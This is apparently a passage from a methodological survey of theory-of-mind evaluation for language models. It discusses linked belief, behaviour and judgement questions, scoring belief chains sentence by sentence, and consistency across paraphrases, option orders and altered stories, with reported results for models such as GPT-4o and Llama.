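When Jung and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it got all five question types right on only 1.7% of the false-belief sets, and on 24.1% with chain-of-thought prompting. In 2026 de Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than most non-reasoning models across several benchmarks, with the largest gap on FANToM. They suggest that the gap is largest there because FANToM requires every question of a type to be right, so inconsistent answers lower the score more. Distilled models, which developers train on the output of larger ones, did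 much worse on FANToM than the other reasoning models. *XToM* (2025) extends FANToM to several languages and tests models including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

Joint scoring has to be part of the design from the start. Jung and colleagues could not use it on their corrected version of ToMi because many stories lacked some of the question types.

### From belief to behaviour and judgement

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) asks models what a character knows, what the character will do, and whether that behaviour was reasonable. In a typical two-sentence story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould. The second is whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould. The third states that she paid and asks whether that was reasonable.

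Language models wrote 3,600 such stories, set in everyday places such as shops, schools and offices. Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators approved on every point. They later also tested models from 2025. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
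| o1-preview, September 2024 | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that Mary was unaware, yet it got more than a third of the behaviour questions wrong. Because its awareness score is so close to 100%, the averages alone are enough to show that its behaviour accuracy was between 63.9% and 65.4% on the stories where it got the awareness question right. They leave a much wider range for how often it got all three questions right, from 2.9% to 40% of the stories.

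Gu and colleagues give enough detail on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to calculate a conditional accuracy. The model got 38.5% of behaviour questions and 54.6% of judgement questions right. It got only the judgement right on 33% of the stories and only the behaviour right on 17%, which leaves about 21.5% with both right. Its judgement was correct on 56% of the stories where it predicted the behaviour correctly and on 54% of the rest, so the two answers were practically unrelated, as in the middle column of the invented example.

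The awareness scores may be misleading. Every SimpleToM story has an unaware character, so a model that always answered "no" to the first question would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on it, while the larger 3B version scored 62.1%. The smaller model's higher score seems more likely to come from a preference for "no" than from better insight. The right answer to the judgement question is always "reasonable", so a model that tends to disapprove when a story contains mould or a hidden defect would score far below chance.

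Gu and colleagues defend using only false beliefs with the same reasoning behind the Sally-Anne test, that a model could answer questions about true beliefs from the facts alone. That is a good reason to score false-belief stories separately, but some stories in which the character knows the facts would still help as a control.

### Finding the first failed link

To locate a failure, the evaluator puts the questions in order and records the first one the model gets wrong on each story. In the middle column of the invented example, the first error is on belief in 10 stories and on behaviour in 36. Gu and colleagues did this and found that most models answered every question correctly on only a small share of stories.

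The method assumes that each answer depends on the one before, which may not be how the model works. On a third of the stories, Llama 3.1 8B predicted the wrong behaviour but then judged correctly. Counting only the first failure in each story would hide this, so it is better to also report every combination of right and wrong answers.

*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with DynToM, a benchmark about mental states that change over time. Each of its 1,100 storylines has five connected scenes. In one storyline, Angela worries about Kevin's unhappiness at work, and a month later she learns that it has got worse. Some of the 78,100 questions ask what a character believes, feels, intends or does in one scene. Others ask whether a mental state changed between scenes, what caused the change, or how the state developed across all five.

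Xiao and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 and 2024. The best, GPT-4o, answered 64.0% of questions correctly, compared with 77.7% for people and 33.0% for the average model. GPT-4o scored close to people on questions about a belief in a single scene (80.9% versus 83.8%), but much lower on questions about how beliefs change (44.5% versus 77.6%).

To find out where GPT-4o went wrong, they grouped each question about change with the questions it depends on. For beliefs, the groups divided as follows.

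| | Question about change right | Question about change wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All supporting answers right | 13% | 13% |
| At least one supporting answer wrong | 16% | 58% |

Most failures began with errors in the supporting answers. GPT-4o got the change right half the time when its supporting answers were all correct and 22% of the time when they were not, so its earlier answers mattered, unlike those of Llama 3.1 8B. Xiao and colleagues attribute the 16% to superficial pattern matching, though some of it is presumably luck, since the questions were multiple-choice.

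Part of the difficulty may come from the answer key, since GPT-4 Turbo planned the characters' mental states before it wrote the dialogue. For Angela, the answer marked correct is that her emotion changed from "concern" to "growing concern and worried", but a careful reader could defend the option that it did not change.

A failed link also isn't enough to tell us why the model failed. DynToM's questions about change require the model to find the right scenes in a long text. When the stories had seven scenes, GPT-4o scored 26% on changes between the third and fourth. When Xiao and colleagues cut everything after the fourth scene, it scored 47% on the same changes. This suggests that the length of the text caused much of the difficulty.

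At the later links, the model may lack knowledge about the world. To predict that Mary will pay, it has to know what shoppers do at a cashier, and to judge her it needs a standard of reasonable conduct. Gu and colleagues give two examples that look alike in the scores but have different causes:

- Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake inside, and her neighbour sees her. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, reasoning about what he would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake. Asked directly, it correctly answered that the neighbour was unaware. This is a failure to apply the belief.
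- William has an infected spider bite under his clothes, and a coworker invites him to a volleyball tournament, expecting him to accept enthusiastically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called this unreasonable whether or not the coworker knew about the bite, because he should have allowed for reasons to decline. That is an opinion about manners, and someone who understood the coworker's knowledge perfectly could hold it.

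Two control questions can separate these causes. The first leaves out the hidden mould. Mary picks up an ordinary can and walks to the cashier, and the model must predict what she will do next. A model that gets this wrong doesn't have enough knowledge about shopping. The second keeps the mould but states that Mary doesn't know about it. If the model answers both controls correctly and fails the original question, it has the necessary knowledge but did not work out by itself that Mary is unaware of the mould, or did not apply this to its prediction.

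### Asking without giving the reasoning away

The main risk of linked questions is that they can prompt reasoning the model would not have done on its own. If an evaluator asks whether Bob saw Alice move the ball, and then asks in the same conversation where Bob will look for it, the first question has already drawn attention to what Bob saw. A correct answer to the second question then doesn't show that the model would have considered this without the hint.

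It is safest to ask each question in a separate conversation that contains only the story. This shows how the model predicts Bob's behaviour when no earlier question has mentioned his mind. Asking the questions in one conversation tests whether the model can use a belief it has just stated, but an early mistake can carry over into later answers. Asking about behaviour first prevents the belief question from influencing that answer, but the model may then choose a belief to fit the behaviour it predicted (a later section deals with question order).

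Gu and colleagues' results show how much the choice matters. They asked the behaviour and judgement questions again, this time including the awareness question and the model's answer to it in the prompt, so that the model had the same information as in a continuous conversation. They also tried several kinds of instruction. Each cell gives the behaviour score, then the judgement score.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
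|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 49.5%, 15.3% | 58.2%, 10.0% | 67.0%, 24.9% |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8%, 39.2% | 57.2%, 35.2% | 77.2%, 39.4% |
| A standing instruction to consider what each person is aware of | 68.6%, 20.5% | 83.3%, 15.4% | 88.9%, 52.2% |
| Its own answer about awareness | 82.8%, 42.2% | 89.5%, 25.8% | 96.9%, 84.1% |
| Step-by-step instruction that mentions awareness | 87.4%, 86.7% | 87.5%, 79.9% | 92.7%, 77.8% |
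| That instruction and its own answer | 93.5%, 94.7% | 94.9%, 90.7% | 96.9%, 96.5% |

An evaluator who used only a continuous conversation might have reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicts behaviour almost perfectly, even though it got a third of the same questions wrong without the reminder.

The standing instruction doesn't tell the model whether Mary is aware of anything, yet it produced more than half of the reminder's improvement on behaviour for all three models. Much of the reminder's benefit on behaviour therefore seems to come from raising the subject of awareness. On judgement, the instruction produced less than half of the improvement. The last row shows that these three models could answer nearly all the questions with enough prompting, so missing world knowledge cannot explain most of their failures.

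Reminders of earlier answers do not help every model. Llama 3.1 8B got 88.1% of the awareness questions right, but its judgement score fell from 54.6% to 27.2% when Gu and colleagues included its awareness answers in the prompt.

Evaluators should run both arrangements and report the difference, which measures how much the model depends on being asked. They should also repeat each question several times. GPT-5 runs only at a setting that makes its answers vary, so two answers from separate conversations can disagree by chance. Gu and colleagues did not try reminders on reasoning models, so it is unknown how much a reminder would reduce GPT-5's drop from 98.5% on awareness to 64.4% on behaviour.

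## Scoring belief states sentence by sentence

Linked questions usually come at the end of a story, so they can miss a belief that the model got wrong halfway through and later corrected. An evaluator can catch such errors by asking after every sentence what Bob believes, then comparing the model's answers with a reference list. Both contain only short entries such as "box" and "basket", so a program can compare them.

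Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for this purpose in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*. They wrote seven scenarios by hand, four with a misleading label (unexpected contents) and three with a moved object (unexpected transfer). They link unexpected contents to the Sally-Anne test and unexpected transfer to the Smarties test, which is the reverse of the standard pairing that Shapira and colleagues give.

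They then altered each scenario in up to ten ways, for example by making the container transparent. Some alterations make no sense in some scenarios, which left 68 tasks, including the seven originals. A template turned each task into 16 questions, or 1,088 in all. Some questions are about a character who hasn't learned the truth, others are about one who has heard it or finds the container open, and control questions are about what the container really holds. The template also swaps the objects, so that "sweets" is correct as often as "vegetables". The main results come from the false-belief questions, which, judging by the published percentages, are only two of the 16 for each task, or 136 in total.

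### Which beliefs to permit

In one of the unaltered stories, Esther finds a paper bag. The researchers recorded what she believes is inside it after each sentence.

| Sentence | Esther's belief about the contents |
|---|---|
| Esther finds an opaque bag she has never seen before | unknown |
| The bag holds sweets and no vegetables | unknown |
| The bag is labelled "vegetables" | unknown |
| Esther doesn't open the bag | unknown |
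| She reads the label | vegetables |

The third entry is still "unknown" because Esther hasn't read the label yet. A model could reasonably assume that someone who finds a labelled bag reads the label straight away, and it would then be marked wrong for following a different convention. *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nickel, Schrewe and Flek, 2024) addressed this in an earlier version of the dataset by telling models that characters do not automatically see objects or read labels.

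Some sentences allow more than one reasonable answer, so each reference is a set of permitted beliefs. In the story of Alice and Bob, Alice puts the ball in the box in the first sentence, but we don't learn that Bob was watching until the second. After the first sentence, "unknown" and "box" are both defensible answers for Bob's belief. The sets for the three sentences would be {unknown, box}, {box} and {box}.

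One answer can restrict the next, so Nickel and colleagues check whether the model's answers form a permitted sequence, as well as whether each belongs to its permitted set. In the tidying story, suppose the evaluator permits {box, basket} both one hour and two hours after Bob leaves. If the model could choose freely from each set, it could answer "basket" after one hour and "box" after two, although nothing has happened to change Bob's mind back.

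The entries don't include reasons, so the scoring can't tell whether a model inferred "basket" from Alice's habit or copied it from the facts. The references also cover only one character's belief about one object, so the model in the original example, which had Bob thinking that Alice believes the ball is in the basket, could still produce a perfect list of where Bob thinks the ball is.

### Marking a chain of beliefs

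Nickel and colleagues call the model's list of beliefs a chain. They count it as correct if it is a "proper subsequence" of a permitted chain, meaning that its entries match the permitted ones in order, it omits only repeated entries, and it ends with the same belief. For Esther, "unknown, vegetables" passes even though the reference has five entries, because it leaves out only repeats of "unknown".

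They also calculated three approximate scores, which are easier to program and give partial credit:

- Longest-common-subsequence precision is the length of the longest series of entries found in the same order in both chains, divided by the length of the model's chain.
- The stricter variant counts only matches that follow the rules of the exact test, except that the two chains need not end with the same belief.
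- Transition overlap is the share of the model's distinct steps from one belief to the next that also occur in the reference.

The scores are easiest to compare on a two-sentence version of the story, in which an opaque bag contains sweets and is labelled "vegetables". The reference for this version is "unknown, vegetables".

| Model's chain | Exact test | Subsequence precision | Stricter variant | Transition overlap |
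|---|---|---|---|---|
| unknown, vegetables | pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sweets, vegetables | fail | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| unknown, sweets | fail | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| vegetables | fail | 1 | 0 | undefined |

The second chain ends correctly, so a test of the final answer would not reveal that the model first credited Esther with knowing about the sweets. The chain's subsequence precision is 1/2 because one of its two entries, "vegetables", matches. Its transition overlap is 0 because the reference doesn't contain its only step, from "sweets" to "vegetables". The zeros for the stricter variant assume that matching must start at the first entry, as in the exact test.

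The last row shows that a model can score well on the approximations by writing less, because they divide by how much the model wrote. The single entry "vegetables" gets a perfect score for subsequence precision, although it omits what Esther believed before she read the label.

The exact test can also pass wrong chains. Suppose a model changes Esther's belief to "vegetables" at the third sentence of the longer story, two sentences too early. It fails if it writes all five entries, because its chain has three entries of "vegetables" and the reference has one, but it passes if it shortens the same mistaken account to "unknown, vegetables". The published program can also accept a chain that stops too soon. If a character believes "box", then "basket", then "box" again, the single entry "box" passes because it matches both the first and last reference beliefs. Evaluators who reuse the program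 can fix both problems by requiring one entry per sentence.

### Accuracy with and without the chain

Nickel and colleagues asked six open-weight models the questions twice, once requesting only an answer and once using chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model wrote an entry for each sentence before answering. Four of the models date from 2023 (Llama 2 70B, Vicuna 33B, Mixtral 8x7B and Yi 34B) and two from 2024 (Llama 3 70B and DBRX), so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives average accuracy on the false-belief questions. Five of the alterations come from earlier work by Tomer Ullman, which the next section covers.

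| Alteration | What changes | Answer only | Chain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Untrustworthy testimony | The character hears about the contents from a known trickster | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Unrelated information | The story includes irrelevant details | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| Another character's belief | The question is about someone other than the main character | 71.5% | 77.1% |
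| Transparent container | The character can see inside | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| Late label | The character filled or labelled the container herself | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| Induction | The character relies on past experience, such as a shop that uses identical bags only for sweets | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| Uninformative label | The character cannot read the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| Changed preposition | The object is on the container, not in it | 32.9% | 24.2% |
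| Automatic change | Green mangoes ripen and turn red, which the character doesn't know will happen | 55.7% | 43.6% |
| Conclusion from sentiment | The character works out what a present is from her parents' certainty that she will like it | 37.6% | 25.5% |
| All false-belief questions | | 49.9% | 53.8% |

Prompting helped a great deal on the unaltered stories but only slightly overall. Without the unaltered stories, the average rises only from about 48% to 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the overall change includes zero for all six models.

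The results for single alterations are even less certain, because each model answered at most 14 questions per alteration, and only eight for uninformative labels. On the "conclusion from sentiment" alteration, Llama 2's score fell from 50% to 21.4%, but the confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of about 60 percentage points to a rise of about 2.

Nickel and colleagues suggest that prompting hurts when the answer depends on an early detail, such as the character being unable to read, because the later steps reduce its influence. They classify six of the alterations as changing something early on about what the character knows, how her surroundings behave or what she can understand. With prompting, accuracy fell on three of these (uninformative label, automatic change and conclusion from sentiment) but rose on the other three, including the 25-point gain on untrustworthy testimony.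 Dependence on an early detail therefore can't fully explain why prompting hurts.

They say a model has "ostensible" theory of mind if it gets more than 50% on the unaltered false-belief questions, and robust theory of mind if it gets more than 50% on every alteration. Four models met the first standard without prompting, but none met the second, with or without prompting. The first standard is very low for so few questions. Llama 2 met it by getting eight of 13 right, and someone tossing a coin to choose between the two objects would do at least that well 29% of the time.

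"Limited" robustness falls between these standards and requires more than 50% on at least five alterations. Nickel and colleagues say only Llama 3 and DBRX meet this standard. In their published figures for answers without a chain of thought, however, Llama 2 also exceeded 50% on five alterations, while Llama 3 exceeded it on four and got exactly 50% on two more.

Averages over all 16 question types are much higher, at 71.5% to 85.3% without prompting, because the other questions are easier than the false-belief ones. Prompting lowered this average for four of the six models, but by at most about two points. A model with a similar average can still make mistakes on almost every task. In the 2024 study, Llama 2 answered 73.7% of the questions correctly but got all 16 right on only three of the 68 tasks.

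### Gains that occur despite wrong chains

Prompting might improve answers for reasons unrelated to the beliefs a model writes down. For instance, the structured format might help even if its entries are wrong. Nickel and colleagues call this a placebo effect. To test for it, they calculated the gain from prompting separately for cases where the model wrote a correct chain and cases where it did not.

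In five models, accuracy rose substantially only where the chains were correct. An earlier anonymous version of the work, *Understanding Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, reports gains with correct chains ranging from 4.9 points for Llama 2 to 15.7 for Llama 3. Mixtral was the exception, as its accuracy also rose where its chains were wrong, sometimes by more than where they were right.

The test is flawed because a chain counts as correct only if it ends with the right belief. If the model then repeats that belief as its answer, every case in the correct-chain group has a right answer, so the group will tend to show a gain even if prompting has no effect.

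Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right without prompting and an unrelated 50 right with it, so prompting has no overall effect. Suppose also that 40 of the second 50 have correct chains. Among those 40 questions, accuracy is 100% with prompting and would be about 50% without it, so prompting seems to add 50 points. Among the other 60, only ten answers are right with prompting, so it seems to lower accuracy by 33 points. Nickel and colleagues read this pattern as evidence that correct reasoning matters.

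The Mixtral result is harder to dismiss, because this selection should lower accuracy in the wrong-chain group. A gain there suggests that something other than a fully correct chain was helping. We can't tell what it was from this result, since a chain with one early mistake fails the exact test even if the rest was useful.

### Whether the chains were faithful

Nickel and colleagues measure faithfulness by the correlation between having a correct chain and having a correct answer. For two yes-or-no measures, the usual statistic is the phi coefficient. If *a* is the number of cases with both right, *b* with only the chain right, *c* with only the answer right and *d* with both wrong, then

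φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Phi is 1 if the chain and the answer are always right or wrong together, and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers call a model faithful if its correlation is at least 0.4 and statistically significant. The table gives phi for the exact test and the equivalent correlations for two of the approximate scores.

| Model | Exact test (φ) | Transition overlap | Subsequence precision |
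|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.584 | 0.435 | 0.398 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.549 | 0.476 | 0.391 |
| DBRX | 0.489 | 0.224 | 0.235 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.429 | 0.281 | 0.304 |
| Vicuna 33B | 0.342 | 0.501 | 0.516 |
| Yi 34B | 0.306 | 0.229 | 0.245 |

They conclude that the models are "mostly faithful", although Vicuna and Yi fall below their threshold on the exact test. The choice of score matters a great deal, since Vicuna has the highest correlation of the six models on both approximations and is the only one to reach 0.4 on subsequence precision.

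More seriously, part of the correlation may be built in, because a correct chain has to end with the right belief, and on most false-belief questions that belief is also the right answer. Suppose a model always repeats the last entry of its chain as its answer, and that this entry is right on 60 of 100 questions. Suppose also that all the earlier entries are right on two thirds of questions, whether or not the last one is. The chain and the answer are then both right on 40 questions, only the answer is right on 20, and both are wrong on the remaining 40. Phi is (40 × 40 − 0 × 20) / √(40 × 60 × 60 × 40), or 0.67.

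This is higher than the figure for any of the six models, even though the earlier entries in the invented case have no connection with the answer. The correlation shows that answers tend to agree with the end of the chain, but it is little evidence about the steps before it. An evaluator could remove most of the built-in correlation by scoring the chain without its last entry, which would reduce phi to 0 in the invented case.

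Even a correlation free of this problem would not show that the chain produced the answer. An easy story could lead to both a good chain and a good answer, or a model could settle on an answer first and then write a chain that leads to it. Nickel and colleagues take their results to mean that models generally aren't making up reasoning to justify a guess, but a model that did so would often produce the same correlation. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to change the chain and see whether the answer changes too (see the section on whether the stated reasoning produced the answer).

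### What the format excludes

The scoring works only if the model returns its beliefs in a fixed structure, so Nickel and colleagues showed each model one worked example and asked for the results in JSON. Asking for a character's belief after every sentence also acts as a reminder, like those in the previous section, so a model's accuracy with these chains may differ from its accuracy when it reasons in its own way.

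The researchers discarded outputs that were not valid JSON. Based on the percentages, Vicuna's results cover 117 of the 136 false-belief questions. With prompting, it got 58 of those right, or 49.6%. Its accuracy on all 136 would be 42.6% if the 19 missing answers were all wrong and 56.6% if they were all right. The other models lost far fewer answers. Evaluators should report how many outputs they discard and the score with those counted as wrong, since a model may be more likely to break the format on the questions that are hardest for it.

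Nickel and colleagues excluded reasoning models because the structure of their traces generally can't be controlled. Responses that de Haan and colleagues quote show the difficulty. In one, the model lists circumstances in which Jake would believe the label on his mislabelled shoe box, such as having forgotten what he packed, and then concludes that he believes the box holds toys. In another, the model goes back and forth over whether Jake is delighted. A program that collected every belief mentioned would include several that the model had considered and rejected, in an order unrelated to the story's.

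An evaluator could let a reasoning model finish its trace and then ask it to fill in the list, but this would test only what the model can report afterwards. Excluding reasoning models matters because de Haan and colleagues found them more robust on altered stories, so the low accuracy of the six older models probably doesn't apply to them.

Hand annotation also limits the method. According to the anonymous version, annotated data is costly and rare, which leaves too few examples for detailed statistics, and the researchers could not yet pinpoint where or why chains go wrong. Finding where they go wrong seems feasible, since the exact test already stops at the first entry that doesn't match and an evaluator could record its position. Finding out why they fail there would require many more stories.

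The number of beliefs to annotate grows quickly with the number of characters. With two characters and one object, an evaluator has to annotate four beliefs after each sentence, because each character has a belief about the object and a belief about the other's belief. With four characters there are 16, so an eight-sentence story needs 128 reference beliefs, some of which will be sets. Nickel and colleagues suggest that future researchers may have to use language models to generate such data. Someone would then have to check the generated beliefs, because a model that confuses Bob's knowledge with Alice's could make the same mistake in the answer key.

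## Testing consistency across wordings, question orders and altered stories

Even if a model lists every belief correctly, it has done so for only one wording of one story. It might have answered differently if Alice had "shifted" the ball, or if the question had offered "basket or box" instead of "box or basket". An evaluator can check by paraphrasing the story without changing what Bob believes, which should leave the answer the same. The evaluator can also alter the story so that Bob believes something different, in which case the answer should change.

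Suppose that in the altered story Alice phones Bob and tells him she is moving the ball to the basket. The table shows how a correct model and three very simple ones would answer.

| How the model answers | Original | Paraphrase | Alice phones about the ball | Alice phones about dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | box | box | basket | box |
| Always "box" | box | box | box (wrong) | box |
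| Wherever the ball really is | basket (wrong) | basket (wrong) | basket | basket (wrong) |
| "Basket" if anyone phones | box | box | basket | basket (wrong) |

A model that always says "box" passes the paraphrase test but fails when Bob learns about the move. A model that always reports the ball's real location answers that altered story correctly without considering Bob, so the evaluator should give credit only when a model gets both the original and the altered version right. The call about dinner helps detect a model that reacts to any unusual detail.

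### Writing the variants

The evaluator starts with a story whose answer nobody disputes and writes several paraphrases, changing one thing at a time where possible. People then check that the meaning is the same. Asking them to compare two versions directly is quick, but they may overlook a difference that would still affect their answers. It is safer to give each version to a separate group and compare the groups' answers, though the groups need to be fairly large. If 80% of people would answer "box" to either version, two groups of twenty could still differ by 25 percentage points by chance.

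Option order and question order need to be varied separately from wording. If the evaluator rewords a question and swaps its options at the same time, either change could explain a different answer. Five wordings, two option orders and two question orders make 20 combinations per story, and running all of them separates the effects. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, with 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. They varied whether the character saw the object being moved, how the last sentence asked about the character's belief, which location the story mentioned first and which it mentioned most recently.

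Finally, the evaluator repeats identical prompts in fresh conversations to measure random variation. Researchers often limit this variation by setting the temperature, a parameter that controls randomness, to zero, but de Haan and colleagues note that many reasoning models don't allow that setting.

Suppose a model answers 400 stories twice from identical prompts, and its two answers agree 92% of the time. It then answers the same stories in two different wordings, and the answers agree 84% of the time. Random variation accounts for about 8 of the 16 points of disagreement, and the other 8 are associated with wording. An evaluator who skipped the repeats would have attributed all 16 points to wording. If we treat the two figures as independent samples, the margin of error on the 8-point difference is about 4.5 points either way. With only 100 stories it would be about 9 points, so the wording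 might have had no effect.

### Three measures of consistency

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of variants that receive the same answer. Five wordings of a story make ten pairs, and the evaluator averages the share over all stories. Worst-wording accuracy is the model's accuracy on the wording with the lowest score. All-variants-correct accuracy is the share of stories for which the model answers every wording correctly.

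These measures can differ greatly. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 stories right on each of five wordings, and each question has two possible answers.

| | Every story fails on exactly one wording | Errors are independent | The same 20 stories fail on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-variants-correct accuracy | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| Pairwise agreement | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| Worst-wording accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |

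In the first column, the model gets a different 20 stories wrong on each of the five wordings, so it gets no story right on all five. The 33% in the second column matches the figure for five linked questions with independent errors. In the third column, the model is perfectly consistent across wordings, but it gets the same 20 stories wrong every time.

Worst-wording accuracy is also biased slightly low, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If the model's true accuracy were 80% on all five wordings and its errors were independent, the lowest of the five scores on 100 stories would typically be about 75%. The evaluator can correct for this by retesting the worst wording on new stories.

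### Swapping the options

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of option order in *Quantifying AI Psychology*. They gave nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, 20 stories with a misleading label and 20 with a moved object. Each story had two questions, one about a belief and one about the facts, each with two options. A model had to answer both correctly to get the story right. They then swapped the order of the options and calculated a match rate, the share of stories that a model got right both times or wrong both times.

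| Model | Label stories: accuracy | Label stories: match rate | Moved-object stories: accuracy | Moved-object stories: match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 0.95 | 85% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 1.00 | 85% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 0.30 | 15% | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 0.40 | 5% | 1.00 |

The accuracy figures appear to be averages over the two option orders. If so, Llama 3 8B solved only two of the 20 label stories in both orders and another 14 in only one. Its accuracy of 45% does not show this inconsistency.

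Mistral 7B's perfect match rate on the moved-object stories is much less impressive than it looks, because the model failed nearly all of them twice. The measure can also give a perfect score to a model whose answers depend only on the order of the options. In one story, Cecilia puts saffron in a drawer and her daughter moves it to the cupboard. The right answers are "drawer" for where Cecilia will look and "cupboard" for where the saffron is. A model that always picked the first option would get one right and one wrong, whichever order the options came in, so it would fail every story twice and get a match rate of 1.00. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the words the model chose rather than whether it was right.

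In a related test, Li and colleagues swapped the contents and the label, so that a bottle of beer labelled "wine" became a bottle of wine labelled "beer". The correct answers swap too, so the test can detect a model that is biased towards one of the words. GPT-4 had a match rate of 1.00 on these label stories, and Llama 3 8B had 0.45.

A model that is robust to option order on one task may not be on another. Li and colleagues also gave the models a multiple-choice test about handling emotional situations, and moved the correct option between positions A, B, C and D. Option order had not affected Llama 3 70B on the false-belief stories, but on this test its accuracy varied across the four positions with a standard deviation of 12 points.

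The one theory-of-mind comparison that includes people is *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024). It asked whether statements about a story were "true or false" or, with the options reversed, "false or true". The order significantly affected the answers of PaLM and GPT-3.5, but not those of Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 or people. LaMDA, the oldest model, answered "true" to every statement and so scored 50%.

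Street and colleagues reduced people's responses to each statement to the majority answer. That answer was "true" for 55.4% of statements with one order and 53.9% with the other. An order effect that swayed a few people in every hundred would rarely change the majority answer, so these results rule out a large effect but not a small one.

### Changing the order of questions

There is little direct evidence on how question order affects results in theory-of-mind tests. Some studies are designed to avoid order effects, so they don't measure them. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that order effects don't apply to its test because each case has only one question. Street and colleagues gave each of their 29,259 human participants a single statement so that no one could learn from earlier ones.

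The closest evidence on question order in models is Gu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o predicted behaviour much better when the prompt included its own earlier answer about awareness. They compared asking about behaviour alone with asking about it after awareness, but a full test of question order would also ask about awareness after behaviour. The best-known related result for people is anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information received when making a judgement, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. That result comes from other kinds of judgement, so it gives a reason to test question order here but no estimate of the effect.

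A fixed question order could affect results even in recent studies. In their Sally-Anne tests, de Haan and colleagues always asked where the object really was before asking about the character's belief. The first question may have hurt performance by putting the real location in the conversation, though it cannot have hurt much, since most models got full marks. Or it may have helped by making the model separate fact from belief.

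To measure the effect of question order with two questions, an evaluator runs half of the conversations in each order and compares the model's accuracy on each question when it comes first and when it comes second. Nothing precedes the first question, so these runs also show how the model answers each question alone. The five linked questions about Bob have 120 possible orders, but five orders are enough to put every question in every position once if the evaluator moves the first question to the end each time.

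### Altered stories and paraphrases in 2023

The best-known altered stories come from Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He was responding to an early version of Michal Kosinski's study, in which GPT-3.5 had done best. He took two of Kosinski's stories, the one about Sam's bag of popcorn and one in which Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box. GPT-3.5 answered the originals correctly, giving a 99% probability that Sam believes the bag holds chocolate and a 98% probability that John thinks the cat is in the basket. Ullman then changed each story in four ways so that the old answer no longer followed.

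| Alteration | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the old answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes tells her that it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
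| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

GPT-3.5 behaved much like the model that always says "box". Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average, because they suggest that a model has memorised answers, as a program might memorise a multiplication table without learning to multiply. He acknowledges that the failures may have other causes, such as a poor grasp of "in" and "on".

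In seven of the eight altered stories, the belief that the correct answer attributes to Sam or John is true, so a model could have passed those seven by reporting the facts and ignoring what the characters believe. Such a model would fail the original stories, and the results are convincing mainly because GPT-3.5 had already passed those.

Ullman also ran a paraphrase test by accident. When GPT-3.5 had to complete "She loves eating" in the story with the transparent bag, it correctly ranked "popcorn" above "chocolate", which got 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite, apparently because the prompt contained an extra space before one sentence, which raised "chocolate" to 53%.

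Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested paraphrases on a larger scale in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*. They mainly studied SymbolicToM, a program that keeps a separate record of what each character has witnessed. When a question asks about Bob, the program gives a language model only the sentences in Bob's record and asks where the ball is. For comparison, they tested two models trained on ToMi. Textual Time Travel, a neural network designed for theory-of-mind tasks, averaged 92.3% on ToMi, and a version of GPT-3 that they fine-tuned on 6,000 ToMi examples averaged 98.5%.

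Sclar and colleagues had GPT-3 reword each of ToMi's sentence templates, then removed the incorrect paraphrases by hand, leaving 9 to 38 versions of each template. On the resulting test, ParaphrasedToMi, Textual Time Travel's score fell 54 points to about 38%. The fine-tuned GPT-3's score fell 40 points on false-belief questions but stayed about the same on the others. Both models had evidently learned ToMi's phrasing along with whatever they had learned about beliefs.

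Models fine-tuned on ToMi had also learned its plots. Sclar and colleagues kept ToMi's phrasing but built three sets of longer or more complicated stories, on which the fine-tuned GPT-3 scored between 32% and 68%. GPT-4, without training on ToMi, scored between 58% and 97%, and with SymbolicToM it scored 100% on all three sets.

### Reasoning models on altered stories

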